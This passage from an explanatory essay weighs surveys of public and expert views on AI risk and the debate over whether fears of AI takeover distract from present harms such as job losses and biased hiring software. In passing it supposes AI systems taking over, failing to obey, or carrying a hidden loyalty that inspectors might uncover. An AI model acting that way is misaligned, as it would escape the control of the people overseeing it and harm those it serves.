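*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) found that 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 56% of AI experts. It also found that 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39% of the experts.

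Pew's experts sound much more optimistic than the Delphi panel, but Pew surveyed people who work on AI or study it, while Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in its risks. Claims that experts are worried about AI and claims that they are optimistic can therefore both be accurate. The questions also differed. Someone can expect AI to do good over twenty years and still see a 10% chance of a disaster in the next five.

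In surveys Pew carried out in 2024, 55% of the public and 57% of experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. This shows concern about individual agency, but it doesn't mean that most of them expect AI to dominate humanity. Both surveys came before the incidents and warnings of 2026, so opinions may have changed.

### Does fear of domination distract from present harms?

Some critics think that talk of AI taking over draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued on Fridman's podcast that discussing how to align a future superintelligence distracts from immediate problems such as job losses. *The AI Con* (2025), by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, criticises the focus on existential risk and calls for more attention to harms such as misinformation and disruption at work. Koçak and colleagues found four speakers who thought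 that fear of doom crowds out more concrete concerns or leads to harmful restrictions.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments, they showed 10,800 people news headlines about AI. Some presented AI as a catastrophic threat, some described its immediate effects on society, and others emphasised its benefits. Participants then said how much various risks worried them.

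In experiments, headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they saw, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that each new fear replaces an old one. But reading a few headlines is different from hearing about AI takeover for years, and the experiments recorded people's stated concerns but not their later actions.

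People can worry about AI takeover and biased hiring software at the same time, but money and law enforcement devoted to one aren't available for the other. Suppose a regulator has 20 inspectors checking software that employers and banks use. If parliament then passes a law on superintelligence and moves 15 of them to AI laboratories, only five are left to check that software, even if the public is as worried about hiring as before. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments couldn't detect this kind of loss.

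To find out whether fear of domination diverts resources from present harms, researchers would need to follow budgets, staff and legislation over several years, and separate diverted money from new money. If parliament paid for 15 extra inspectors because voters feared takeover, the 20 inspectors already working on present harms could carry on as before. The fear might even help victims of those harms, if it persuaded politicians to regulate an industry they had left alone.

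Some measures would help with both dangers. If a rule let outsiders inspect AI systems, they could find a hidden loyalty as well as a bias against poor applicants. Other measures address only one danger. Retraining workers, for example, would do nothing to make AI obey. Saeri and colleagues point out that safeguards built into a model can't fix problems caused by the structure of the market, and that those problems need competition policy and protection for workers. A government that spent its whole AI budget on alignment would therefore leave inequality largely untouched.

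Six of the podcast speakers had the opposite fear, that complacency and denial would delay work on AI safety until it was too late. They have a point, because people may be unable to undo a takeover by AI or rule by a few people using it. But that doesn't justify neglecting present harms, since a worker who loses her job this year needs help this year.

When Saeri and colleagues made all 272 experts choose the three risks that worried them most, no risk came close to a majority. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%, followed by power concentration, at 23.5%. About 22% chose each of disinformation, the loss of a shared reality, and dangerous capabilities. The experts did not agree on either takeover or present harms as the main concern.
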